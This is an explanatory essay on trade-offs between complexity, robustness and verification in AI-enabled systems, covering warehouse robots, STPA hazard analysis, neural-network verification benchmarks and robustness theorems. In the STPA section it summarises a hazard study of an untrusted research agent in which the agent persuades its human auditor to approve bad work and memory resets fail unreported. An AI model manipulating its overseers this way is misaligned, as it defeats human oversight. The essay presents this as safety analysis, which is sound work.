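# Complexity, robustness and verifiability in engineered AI systems

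## What complexity, robustness and verifiability mean

Engineers weigh a system's complexity, robustness and verifiability when they build it and when they decide whether to trust it. A complex system has many different parts that interact. A robust system keeps working when conditions change. A system is verifiable if someone can show in advance that it will do what it must. Engineers want every system to be both robust and verifiable, but these goals often conflict. A simple design is easy to check but often fails outside the conditions its builders had in mind, and the parts they add to prevent such failures make it harder to check. The problem is worse in AI systems, because usually nobody wrote their most capable parts by hand.

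### Two warehouse robots

Suppose a robot carries boxes through a warehouse and must not hit anything. Robot A, the simplest version, has one laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to whatever lies ahead by timing the reflection of a light pulse. Its only rule is to stop when the reading falls to 1.5 metres. If the robot drives at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. The total of 1.2 metres is less than 1.5, so robot A never hits a stationary object that its rangefinder has detected by the time the object is 1.5 metres away. This is the whole safety argument, and anyone who knows some school physics can check it.

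If the warehouse installs a clear glass partition, most of the laser light passes through it, the rangefinder returns the distance to the shelves behind, and robot A drives into the glass at full speed. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only objects that register on the rangefinder, and clear glass mostly doesn't.

Robot B, the engineers' remedy, has several cameras, a detector that marks the objects in each picture, and a program called a planner that picks a path around the marked objects. The detector can detect glass because it responds to frames, door handles and reflections, though no programmer wrote a rule about any of these. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns the numbers in a picture into the numbers of an answer. Each step multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a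 simple curve or threshold. Such a detector typically has millions of parameters. An automatic procedure called training sets them by running through many labelled pictures and adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Training can produce a detector that does very well on pictures like those it was trained on, but it is much harder to tell what the detector will do with other pictures. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the behaviour. Attackers can exploit this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer.

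Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also neural networks, but far larger and trained to continue text. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools. A warehouse agent might read the stock list, order a part, read the supplier's reply and send a robot to the loading bay. Putting an agent in charge of a fleet of robot Bs further increases the portion of the system that no short argument covers.

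### Robustness

In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define a [property] of a [system] as robust if it stays [invariant] under a [set of perturbations]. A perturbation, or disturbance, is a change in input, environment or component that may affect the system. A claim of robustness has little content until somebody fills in all four bracketed blanks, so it is not enough to call robot B robust and robot A fragile.

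To fill in the blanks for robot A, we might take the system to be the robot moving at 2 metres per second, the property to be that it hits nothing, invariance to mean no collisions at all (rather than, say, one a year), and the disturbances to be any rearrangement of opaque, stationary objects. Robot A is robust under this description, but fragile if the disturbances also include glass. Robot B may well cope with glass, but its cameras fail when the lights are off, while robot A still works because it supplies its own light. Which robot is more robust therefore depends on the disturbance.

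The definition must also specify how large a disturbance the system has to withstand, so *On the complexity of engineered systems and its effect on protocol deployment* adds "up to some limit". Robot A has 0.3 metres to spare, so its brakes can weaken from 2 to about 1.54 metres per second squared, a loss of a little under a quarter, before it needs more than 1.5 metres to stop.

Alderson and Doyle treat several other engineering qualities as forms of robustness. Reliability is robustness to component failure, efficiency is robustness to scarce resources, and scalability is robustness to changes in the system's size. These qualities can conflict. For example, a very efficient design may be unreliable because it has no spare components. Alderson and Doyle argue that calling a system robust without naming a property or a disturbance means, at most, that its designers handled such trade-offs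 well.

### Complexity

Complexity has no agreed definition. Alderson and Doyle distinguish three meanings of the word: the number and variety of a system's parts, the connections and interactions between them, and the range of behaviour that results. Robot B exceeds robot A in all three, but a system can exceed another in one without exceeding it in the others.

A stone has an enormous number of molecules, but nobody thinks it is complex, as Wladawsky-Berger (2008) points out in a summary of the work of Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson. A system of three bodies that attract one another by gravity has hardly any parts, yet its motion can be chaotic and unpredictable over the long term. A neural network repeats multiplication, addition and a simple curve millions of times, and its complexity lies in how these parts are connected and in what the whole network does.

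Some writers reserve the word "complexity" for interaction between actors. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) holds that scale alone makes a system complicated, and that complexity comes from non-linear coupling between different actors who adapt to incentives. By that definition, robot B alone in an empty hall is merely complicated, but it becomes part of a complex system once forklift drivers learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it. The definition is a sensible warning against studying the robot in isolation, but it is too narrow for someone who has to check the robot's software, because a million interdependent parameters are hard to check even when the hall is empty.

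### Testing and verification

A specification states precisely what property a system must have and under what conditions. Testing means running the system on some of the cases the specification covers. Verification means showing that the system meets the specification in all of them.

A classic example comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whose *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) asks how anyone could know that a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, in a computer at his university, was correct. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A chip that managed a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but it would need about 10²² years to test the 2¹²⁸ multiplications possible with the 64-bit integers now in common use.

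Testing can reveal bugs, but it can prove that there are none only when the inputs are few enough to try every one. Dijkstra concluded that testing can never show the absence of bugs, but *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes this exception, and Dijkstra's own example allows for it. Few AI components meet this condition. A picture of a million pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, can take 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number more than seven million digits long.

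The remaining option is to argue from how the mechanism works. The argument for robot A relies on its having one sensor, one rule and one set of brakes, and it covers every stationary object that registers on the rangefinder in time, whatever its size or shape. Robot B's engineers can print out every parameter of its neural network, so the common description of it as a black box isn't quite right. But the printout doesn't divide into steps from which a person could build a similar argument. Dijkstra wanted programs to be "usefully structured", which requires more than being open to inspection. Formal methods can translate a network into a large set of constraints and search for a violation, but *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025), a study of AI in mobile networks, observes that the traditional ones lack scalability.

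It also takes less evidence to show that a fault exists than to rule one out. One simulated run in which robot B hits a shelf refutes the claim that it never hits anything, but a million clean runs don't prove the claim. In *Robustness and the Internet*, Doyle, Low and colleagues (2002) connect this to the theory of computation, where most verification problems fall into a class called co-NP. In this class, a false claim always has a short refutation, but a true one may not have a short proof. They add that many practical cases turn out to have short proofs anyway, which they call remarkable and do not claim to understand fully.

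### The argument that robustness requires complexity

Why not just build simple things? The best-known answer comes from Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, and various co-authors. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, maintain that elaborate internal structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour belong together and are no accident of history. (Their model, highly optimized tolerance, treats design as the spending of limited resources against expected disturbances.)

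In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, Csete and Doyle (2002) argue that most of the complexity in systems such as a Boeing 777 is there to keep a fairly simple function going in bad conditions. The aircraft has 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. If nearly all of them were removed, it would have about the same lift, mass and cruising speed in a wind tunnel, but it would lack the control systems it needs to fly through real weather. The bacterium *E. coli* looks similar, since biologists at the time had classed fewer than 300 of its roughly 4,000 genes as essential.

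I find no fault with this as an account of what the extra parts are for.

The example does not show whether a simpler design could have done the same job, because it compares the real 777 with a stripped-down version rather than a better design.

The added parts can also cause new failures. Csete and Doyle imagine a Lego vehicle that its builder first puts on wheels, then motorises, then equips to avoid obstacles. The last step raises cost and complexity by orders of magnitude. Without the control system, the toy just rolls, but a small bug in a working control system could make it steer into obstacles. Similarly, Robot A can fail to stop, but Robot B could steer towards everything its detector marks if its planner had one wrong sign.

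When this repeats over years, it becomes a spiral in which each remedy creates a weakness that needs another. In a companion paper that shares the title *Robustness and the Internet*, Willinger and Doyle (2002) trace one such spiral through TCP, the rules by which computers on the internet send data reliably. TCP handled lost packets by sending them again. In October 1986 the network suffered the first of several "congestion collapses", in which throughput fell by as much as a factor of a thousand while the links filled up with retransmissions. Van Jacobson proposed new algorithms that made senders start slowly and back off when packets went missing. The algorithms worked, but they made TCP more complex. Wireless links, which came later, lose packets because of corrupted bits, and TCP treated those losses as congestion. Engineers added a layer of local retransmission, but how it interacted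 with TCP's own retransmission was still poorly understood when Willinger and Doyle wrote.

*Some Internet Architectural Guidelines and Philosophy* (RFC 3439; Bush and Meyer, 2002) quotes Doyle's premise that the need for robustness drives most complexity, and advises designers of large networks to seek the simplest possible solutions. Its Simplicity Principle states that complexity is the main obstacle to efficient scaling. One of the memo's examples is an outage of AT&T's telephone network. A switch crashed and recovered, its recovery caused neighbouring switches to crash, and their recovery did the same to the switches around them. The bug was in the crash-recovery code, which existed only to make the network robust. Bush and Meyer concede that there is no agreed measure of a network's complexity, so their principle is based on engineering experience rather than measurement.

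### Two claims that can fail separately

The argument that robustness trades off against verifiability combines the claim that robustness requires complexity with the claim that complexity hinders verification. Doyle's work supports only the first claim. Doyle and colleagues thought robustness and verifiability were compatible and hoped to prove both within one theory. The second claim is closer to the view of Bush and Meyer, who warn that a system becomes harder to model and analyse as it grows more complex.

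Recent papers on AI state the pessimistic view more strongly. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) proposes that complete formal guarantees are possible only for AI systems in tightly bounded worlds. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a theorem that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour whose shortest description exceeds a certain length. The theorem rules out a universal verifier, but it does not show that a particular robot can't be verified. To get around the limit, the same paper recommends supplying each behaviour with its own proof, so that a checker only has to check that proof.

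Either claim can be false in an ordinary warehouse. Someone could stick a strip of opaque tape across the glass at the height of robot A's laser. The robot would then stop in time without any new parts, and the same one-line argument would still apply, so it would become robust to glass without becoming more complex. Robot B's planner may run to thousands of lines, but a very short program can check its paths by measuring the distance from each path to each marked object. The check does not cover a pane of glass that the detector failed to mark.

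## Writing down what the system must do and what it must withstand

Robot A hit the glass although its rangefinder, rule and brakes all worked. An engineer who had listed its parts and asked how each might break would not have predicted the accident. It is safer to start from unwanted outcomes and work back to the parts. The best-known procedure for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which assumes that accidents can come from interactions between working parts.

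### From losses to requirements

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, meaning harm to anything the people involved value. In the warehouse these might be an injured worker, broken goods and late orders. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The robot's main hazard is that it is moving while an obstacle is nearer than its stopping distance. "Brake failure" is only one possible cause of that hazard, and analysts who list it as the hazard tend to overlook causes unrelated to brakes. "The robot moves unsafely" is also a poor hazard statement, because the analysis is meant to define "unsafe".

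Inverting the hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. Whenever the robot moves, every obstacle must be further away than the robot's stopping distance. The constraint does not specify a sensor or program, so the designers can still choose either robot A or robot B.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. A supervisor sets priorities for the agent that runs the fleet, the agent sends robots to destinations, and each robot's controller commands its motor and brakes. Rangefinder readings, wheel speeds and delivery reports travel the other way. Each controller acts on a process model, its stored picture of what it controls. The diagram alone exposes a flaw here, because the agent can send a robot down an aisle but has no way to find out that someone has just mopped it.

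The third step takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard. There are four ways, which look like this for the robot's Stop command:

| How the command causes a hazard | Example | Requirement on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | An obstacle is 1.5 m away and the controller sends nothing | Send Stop whenever an obstacle is within 1.5 m |
| It comes in the wrong situation | The robot halts on a forklift crossing | Do not stop on a crossing unless an obstacle is within 1.5 m |
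| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The command follows the reading by half a second | Send Stop within 0.1 s of the reading |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The reading flickers and the controller releases the brakes at 1 m/s | Keep braking until the wheels stop |

The right-hand column follows templates from Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020), such as "Controller X shall provide CMD Y within F seconds of G". Leveson and Thomas state that the four categories of ways a command can go wrong are provably complete, but this claim doesn't cover the situations in which a command might go wrong. The team will write down the forklift crossing, for example, only if someone on it knows about the forklifts.

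The numbers have to come from physics, and they depend on one another. Robot A needs 1.2 metres to stop and has 1.5, which leaves 0.3 metres spare. The controller team could use all of that by allowing a delay of 0.25 seconds, because 2 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 metres. The brake team could also use all of it by letting the brakes weaken to 1.54 metres per second squared. Either change alone would be fine, but with both the robot needs 1.8 metres and hits the obstacle. Somebody has to divide the 0.3 metres between the teams before they start work.

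The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a hazardous command might occur or why a correct one might have no effect. Glass in robot A's path is an example of the first kind, because the robot's process model shows the path as clear. The Mars Polar Lander was probably the most expensive example. Its leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements omitted them, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a spacecraft scenario of this kind to show an accident in which the software worked as designed. A wet floor is an example of the second kind, because the wheels can slide even when the controller sends Stop on time and the brakes grip.

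### STPA on AI systems

AI companies have mostly looked for hazards through workshops and expert discussion. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an untrusted language-model agent that does research inside an AI company. Mylius traced four hazardous commands to their causes. In one scenario, staff notice a problem but delay shutting the agent down because of a deadline, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, a command to reset the agent's memory fails and nothing reports the failure. In a third, the agent persuades its human auditor to approve bad work. A study of the software alone could easily miss this scenario, because it depends on the auditor being open to persuasion as well as the agent having a way to persuade them.

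This list is useful, but the test was easy. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, the analysis covered one scenario on paper, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same things. Mylius also cites a Google pilot that offers better evidence of the effort required. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a running service, and Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

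Mylius also suggests that language models could do much of the analysis, since STPA splits it into small, traceable tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out STPA. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

### The robot's specification

For the warehouse robot, the result fits on a card:

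- **Property:** the robot never touches a stationary obstacle.
- **Operating limits:** its top speed is 2 metres per second, it reacts within 0.1 seconds, and its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared on a dry, level floor.
- **Disturbances included:** any number and arrangement of obstacles, opaque or glass; lights on or off; any load up to the rated maximum.
- **Disturbances left out:** wet or oily floors, slopes, moving people and vehicles, obstacles that first come into view at less than 1.5 metres, and broken sensors or brakes.

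People are most tempted to skip the last line of the card. Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. The robot now needs 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.2 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle detected at 1.5 metres while still moving at about 1.2 metres per second. The engineers could exclude wet floors and make someone responsible for keeping robots off them. Or they could include wet floors and lower the top speed to 1.6 metres per second, which would make the robot a fifth slower on dry floors too. Either choice is defensible if it is written on the card.

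Neither robot meets this specification as built, since robot A fails on glass and robot B fails in the dark. Opaque tape on the glass would solve robot A's problem, but then "every pane has tape at the height of the laser" becomes an operating condition that someone has to check regularly.

### Properties that have no formula

Speeds and distances have units, so the constraint on the robot is an inequality that a computer can check. "Recognise a person" is different. Robot B's engineers would like to require that the detector mark every person in every picture, but nobody can define the set of pictures that show a person except by asking people to look at them. Engineers therefore verify a proxy, a property they can compute and hope will go along with the one they want. A common choice is to take one picture that a human has labelled and prove that no change to its pixels below a fixed size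 alters the network's answer. (How such proofs work is a matter for the section on verifying neural networks.)

The gap is easiest to see with language. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark called safeNLP with two small networks. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical queries, where a chatbot's bad advice could hurt someone. To build a test case, the benchmark's designers took a sentence and generated variants by altering its characters, words and phrasing. An embedding program turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, or a point in 30-dimensional space. The designers then drew the smallest box around those points, using the lowest and highest value of each number. For each of the 1,080 problems, the verifier has 20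 seconds to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, or to find one that it misclassifies.

A successful proof covers every point in the box, but a box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and most of them combine extreme values from different variants and may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't cover it. Worse, a sentence with a different meaning may land inside, and the proof then guarantees the wrong answer for it. *NLP Verification* (2024), which sets out the method behind the benchmark, acknowledges that boxes are geometrically imprecise, and shrinks or splits them to exclude known sentences of the opposite class. This only works up to a point, because very small regions contain almost no embedded sentences.

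The proofs are still useful, because a network that changes its answer inside the box has a weakness worth knowing about. But "verified" means only that the answer stays the same throughout the box, which doesn't show that the network understands the question.

Engineers relied on proxies long before neural networks. Aircraft software must keep the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown, from working in the air. The software can't directly measure whether the aircraft is on the ground, so it uses proxies such as the weight on the wheels and how fast they spin. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water. The software didn't register the landing, so the pilots couldn't activate the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

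### Can anyone specify harm in general?

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which requires much more than a stopping distance. Each AI system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee could be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of a given harm. This is quite feasible for the warehouse robot, since its world model is mostly the equations of braking.

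Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two items for a general-purpose system. Whether an agent that negotiates with suppliers or advises patients does harm depends on how people respond, and nobody has equations for that. "Harm" also raises the same difficulty as "person", and people disagree about what counts as harm. A proof based on a mistaken world model can still be valid, so checking the proof does not reveal the mistake.

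Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes its own uncertainty. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann calls for specifications that can limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, and monitors that check whether incoming observations still fit the model. If the robot's model allows braking to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2 metres per second squared, a proof can cover the whole range, but only if the top speed is kept just under 1.2 metres per second. This handles a known quantity with an unknown value, but it doesn't help robot A, whose model doesn't include glass. A monitor might not help either, because a rangefinder that measures the distance to the shelves behind the glass returns an ordinary reading.

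So the dispute is more about missing variables than imprecise ones. On missing variables, the critics seem to have the better argument for any system that deals with the public, but the supporters' case is much stronger for closed systems with few ways to affect the world.

Dalrymple also led the main attempt to put the idea into practice, a British programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan has since changed a good deal, which ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes to the speed of AI progress. By Ammann's account, the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for proof, and timely international agreement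 on gatekeepers became less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million, and the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Ammann directs the programme, which ends in 2027.

ARIA did not attribute the change to the difficulty of writing world models, so the change does not by itself settle the disagreement. It does make the test easier, because the definition of a programming language supplies much of the world model for software. Physical systems need fieldwork. For one of the programme's existing projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals as well as building mathematical models. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But the thesis also accepts that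 as AI takes over the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

### How specifications go wrong

A property is too weak if a useless system can satisfy it. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies "never touch a stationary obstacle". The remedy is to add what the robot is for, such as delivering each box within ten minutes, and then to imagine the laziest or most annoying machine that would still comply. The verification competition's object-detection benchmark contains another example of a weak property. A network passes if, under every allowed change to the picture, at least one sufficiently confident detection still identifies the original object. A detector could pass while also marking ten objects that aren't there, and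 a robot that relied on it would hardly move.

Unwritten assumptions are harder to find because everyone involved shares them. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The designers had evidently assumed that a car moving this way was being stolen. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices disabled them at sea, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as its designers intended. Investigators of this kind of error usually look for a broken part and don't find one. It helps to go through the specification beforehand and ask what must be true of the site for each number and noun to hold.

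The hardest error to resist is choosing disturbances because the verifier can handle them. Another benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly. Its examples of allowed movement are a hundredth of a millimetre in one direction or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark's description calls these movements tiny, and they are reasonable for comparing verifiers. But a robot that travels at 2 metres per second and takes 30 pictures a second moves nearly 7 centimetres between pictures, more than 6,000 times the distance in the example. Before anyone writes "robust to camera motion" on the card, the engineers should take a minute to compare the verified disturbance with the movement the robot will make on the job.

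## Deciding how much complexity robustness requires

Once the card lists the disturbances, the engineers have to choose parts that will withstand them. Carlson and Doyle would expect the system to need many parts, because they hold that robustness and elaborate structure go together. The strip of tape on the glass is a counterexample, but one warehouse isn't enough to decide the question. The evidence for Carlson and Doyle's view is a calculation, some theorems about neural networks and a fair number of measurements, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

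### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the warehouse has two halls of equal size, and the owner can afford to divide them into five fireproof compartments in all. A fire destroys the compartment in which it starts and nothing else, so a fire in a hall with r equal compartments costs 1/r of that hall's stock. The robots charge their batteries in the first hall, where 16 fires out of 17 start. The remaining one starts in the second hall. The expected loss per fire, as a fraction of one hall's stock, is

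(16/17)/r₁ + (1/17)/r₂, with r₁ + r₂ = 5.

This is a small instance of highly optimized tolerance, Carlson and Doyle's model of design. Manning, Carlson and Doyle derive the general solution in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* (2005). When barriers divide a line, as they do here, each region's share of the budget should be proportional to the square root of its probability. Since √16 is 4 and √1 is 1, the first hall gets four compartments and the second stays undivided. The expected loss is then 4/17 + 1/17 = 0.294. If compartments could be split in half, an even division would give each hall 2.5 and an expected loss of 1/2.5 = 0.4.

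Suppose someone then moves the chargers to the second hall but leaves the walls where they are. The probabilities swap, and the expected loss rises to (1/17)/4 + (16/17)/1 = 0.956, more than three times the planned figure. The even split still loses 0.4, because its loss does not depend on the probabilities. Manning and colleagues see this pattern as the essence of the model: a system that copes well with common disturbances may be extremely fragile to rare ones, or to a flaw in its design.

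The four-and-one layout is fragile because it fits one forecast closely. The number of parts can't explain the fragility, since both layouts have five compartments. The owner can protect against a wrong forecast by adding walls. To keep the loss at 0.294 wherever the fires start, each hall needs 1/0.294 = 3.4 compartments, for a total of 6.8, or 36% more than five. Robustness to a wrong forecast therefore does require extra parts in this case, but not a great many.

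The model also predicts that if a system allocates its resources this way, its losses should follow a mathematical pattern called a power law, in which small losses are common and large ones rare. Manning and colleagues report good agreement with the sizes of wildfires, web files and power cuts. That suggests real losses resemble those of a tuned system, but it is weak evidence that the tuning was necessary, since nobody compared these systems with simpler ones.

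Training a neural network is a similar optimisation. It lowers the average error over the training pictures. If one picture in 10,000 shows glass, a parameter that helps only with glass hardly changes that average. Robot B's detector may therefore resemble the second hall in how it handles glass, which is where robot A failed.

### Tasks on which every simple classifier fails

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, wanted to explain why engineers could train accurate networks but not robust ones. One possible reason is that robust classifiers have to be more complex, and Nakkiran constructed tasks for which this is provably true.

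In the first task, the right answer is either +1 or −1. The classifier receives a long list of numbers, each of which equals the right answer with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A classifier counts as simple if it is linear, that is, if it multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. With 100,000 numbers and every weight set to 1, the total has the correct sign and a size of about 2,000, give or take a few hundred, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

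An attacker who may shift every number by up to 0.5 can move that total by 50,000. Random noise of the same size does no harm because it mostly cancels out, but the attacker pushes every number in the same direction. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the attacker can always move the total by at least 25 times its average distance from zero. A rule that uses only one number withstands the attack, because a 1 that falls to 0.5 is still positive, but it is right only 51% of the time.

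Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely. A classifier that rounds is no longer linear, so the theorem holds, but the rounding takes one line of code and can be proved to work in one sentence. Complexity of this kind hardly makes verification harder.

Nakkiran anticipates this objection and gives a second task, in which the classifier sees a string of bits and one small number that reveals the answer. The answer can also be computed from the bits, but this takes time exponential in the length of the string. Without an attacker, a simple classifier can read the number and never make a mistake. But an attacker can erase the number with a tiny change, and a classifier then has to compute the answer from the bits.

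A detector that recognised glass partitions by the manufacturer's sticker would have the same weakness. It would score perfectly until someone removed the stickers, and then the task would require a detector that could recognise the glass itself. Nakkiran concedes that functions as hard as the one in the proof are unlikely to occur in nature. The result therefore disproves only the claim that robustness never requires much added complexity, and we would have to measure how often real tasks resemble the one in the proof.

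### The law of robustness

A later theorem covers many more tasks and gives roughly the size a network has to be. It concerns the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output can change as the input changes. Suppose a network outputs +1 for "obstacle" and −1 for "clear", and we scale the pictures so that a typical one has length 1. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, an output of +1 can't fall to zero unless the picture changes by at least 1. If the constant is 50, a change of 0.02 may be enough.

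Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each consisting of d numbers, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has n = 50,000 training examples. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and nd is about 154 million.

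| Parameters | Least possible Lipschitz constant, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3 |
| 154 million | 1 |

Fitting the 50,000 examples takes about one parameter per example, but fitting them smoothly takes d times as many, or about 150 million.

The proof is a counting argument. It assumes that the data has a property called isoperimetry, which means that in a space of many dimensions d, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed network with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a chance of at most about e^(−nd/L²) of matching n random labels. Trying many networks improves the odds, but p parameters of limited size yield only about e^p networks that differ appreciably. Unless p is at least about nd/L², almost certainly none of them fits, and rearranging this condition gives the law.

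The argument requires that the pictures satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do, and that the parameters not be astronomically large. The labels must also contain some noise, and the network must fit them more closely than the noise should allow, which means that it has memorised some of the errors. Engineers can therefore avoid the law by stopping training before the network starts memorising. If they instead compress a large network by distilling it into a small one, the law still applies to the small one almost as strongly.

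Real pictures may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the condition and obtains a weaker bound of order √(n/p), which holds for any bounded data. For CIFAR-10, this bound falls to 1 at only 50,000 parameters. The paper also gives a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. With 3,072 dimensions this second bound is almost exactly 1, so it rules out nothing, but with 50,000 examples in three dimensions it would be about 37.

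Because the law assumes a limit on the size of the parameters, a small network might still achieve a smooth fit with enormous weights that nearly cancel. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this can happen with three or more layers. For two layers the question stayed open until July 2026, when *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the law for networks built from straight-line pieces, including the common ReLU networks, whose units replace negative sums with zero.

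Each unit of such a network puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel. If the function is smooth, every crease must be mild, so an equivalent network with moderate weights exists. The resulting bound is of order √(n/m) for m units, up to a logarithmic factor. A smooth fit to CIFAR-10 would therefore take about 50,000 units with 3,072 weights each, again about 154 million weights in total. For units with curved responses, Shmalo settles only some cases.

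These results show that a small network can't be smooth, but not that a large one will be. To prove that the law is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right height on every training example, which takes n(d + 1) parameters and gives a Lipschitz constant of order 1. The output is zero on any picture far from all the examples. Such a network is large and smooth but useless, because it has memorized the training pictures and learned nothing about obstacles.

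Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to errors on new pictures. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proved part of the connection by showing that a network that has memorised noise and is smooth enough must have a higher robust error on new data than on its training data. Engineers who measure such a network's robustness on its training pictures will therefore overestimate its robustness on new ones.

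The figure of 150 million isn't a firm minimum either. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixel count suggests, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller "effective dimension" in place of d. Wu and colleagues point out that a model with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. That would agree with the law if the effective dimension were 20, since 50,000 × 20 is a million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger pictures, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this highly speculative. Wu and colleagues write that 10 to 100 million are enough. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because "robust" has a different meaning in each paper, and an engineer shouldn't use either to choose the size of a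 detector.

### What larger and more robust networks gain and lose

Measurements show that larger networks tend to be more robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with about 20 million to almost 3 billion parameters. They changed colours, laid geometric patterns over pictures, manipulated objects, applied corruptions and switched to artistic renditions. They then measured what share of the pictures each model had originally classified correctly it now got wrong. This share fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. Because large models are usually trained on more data, they also fitted both factors together. Size then accounted for 12.5 points and data for only 0.5.

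Individual models differ widely from the trend. It predicts that a model with 198 million parameters will fail on about 30% of the altered pictures, but one model of that size, Swinv2-L, failed on only 16.8%. Its design and training helped about as much as a tenfold increase in size would have. The tests also left out the strongest attackers, who can inspect a network's parameters and compute the most damaging change. The trend is therefore good evidence about glare, dirt and odd colours, but much weaker evidence about sabotage.

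The usual defence against deliberate attack is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. This makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures, by an amount that papers rarely state. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the loss for 186 robust networks by comparing each with ordinary networks, of the same design where possible. The average loss of accuracy against networks of matching design ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the easiest of four tests to 17.5 on the hardest.

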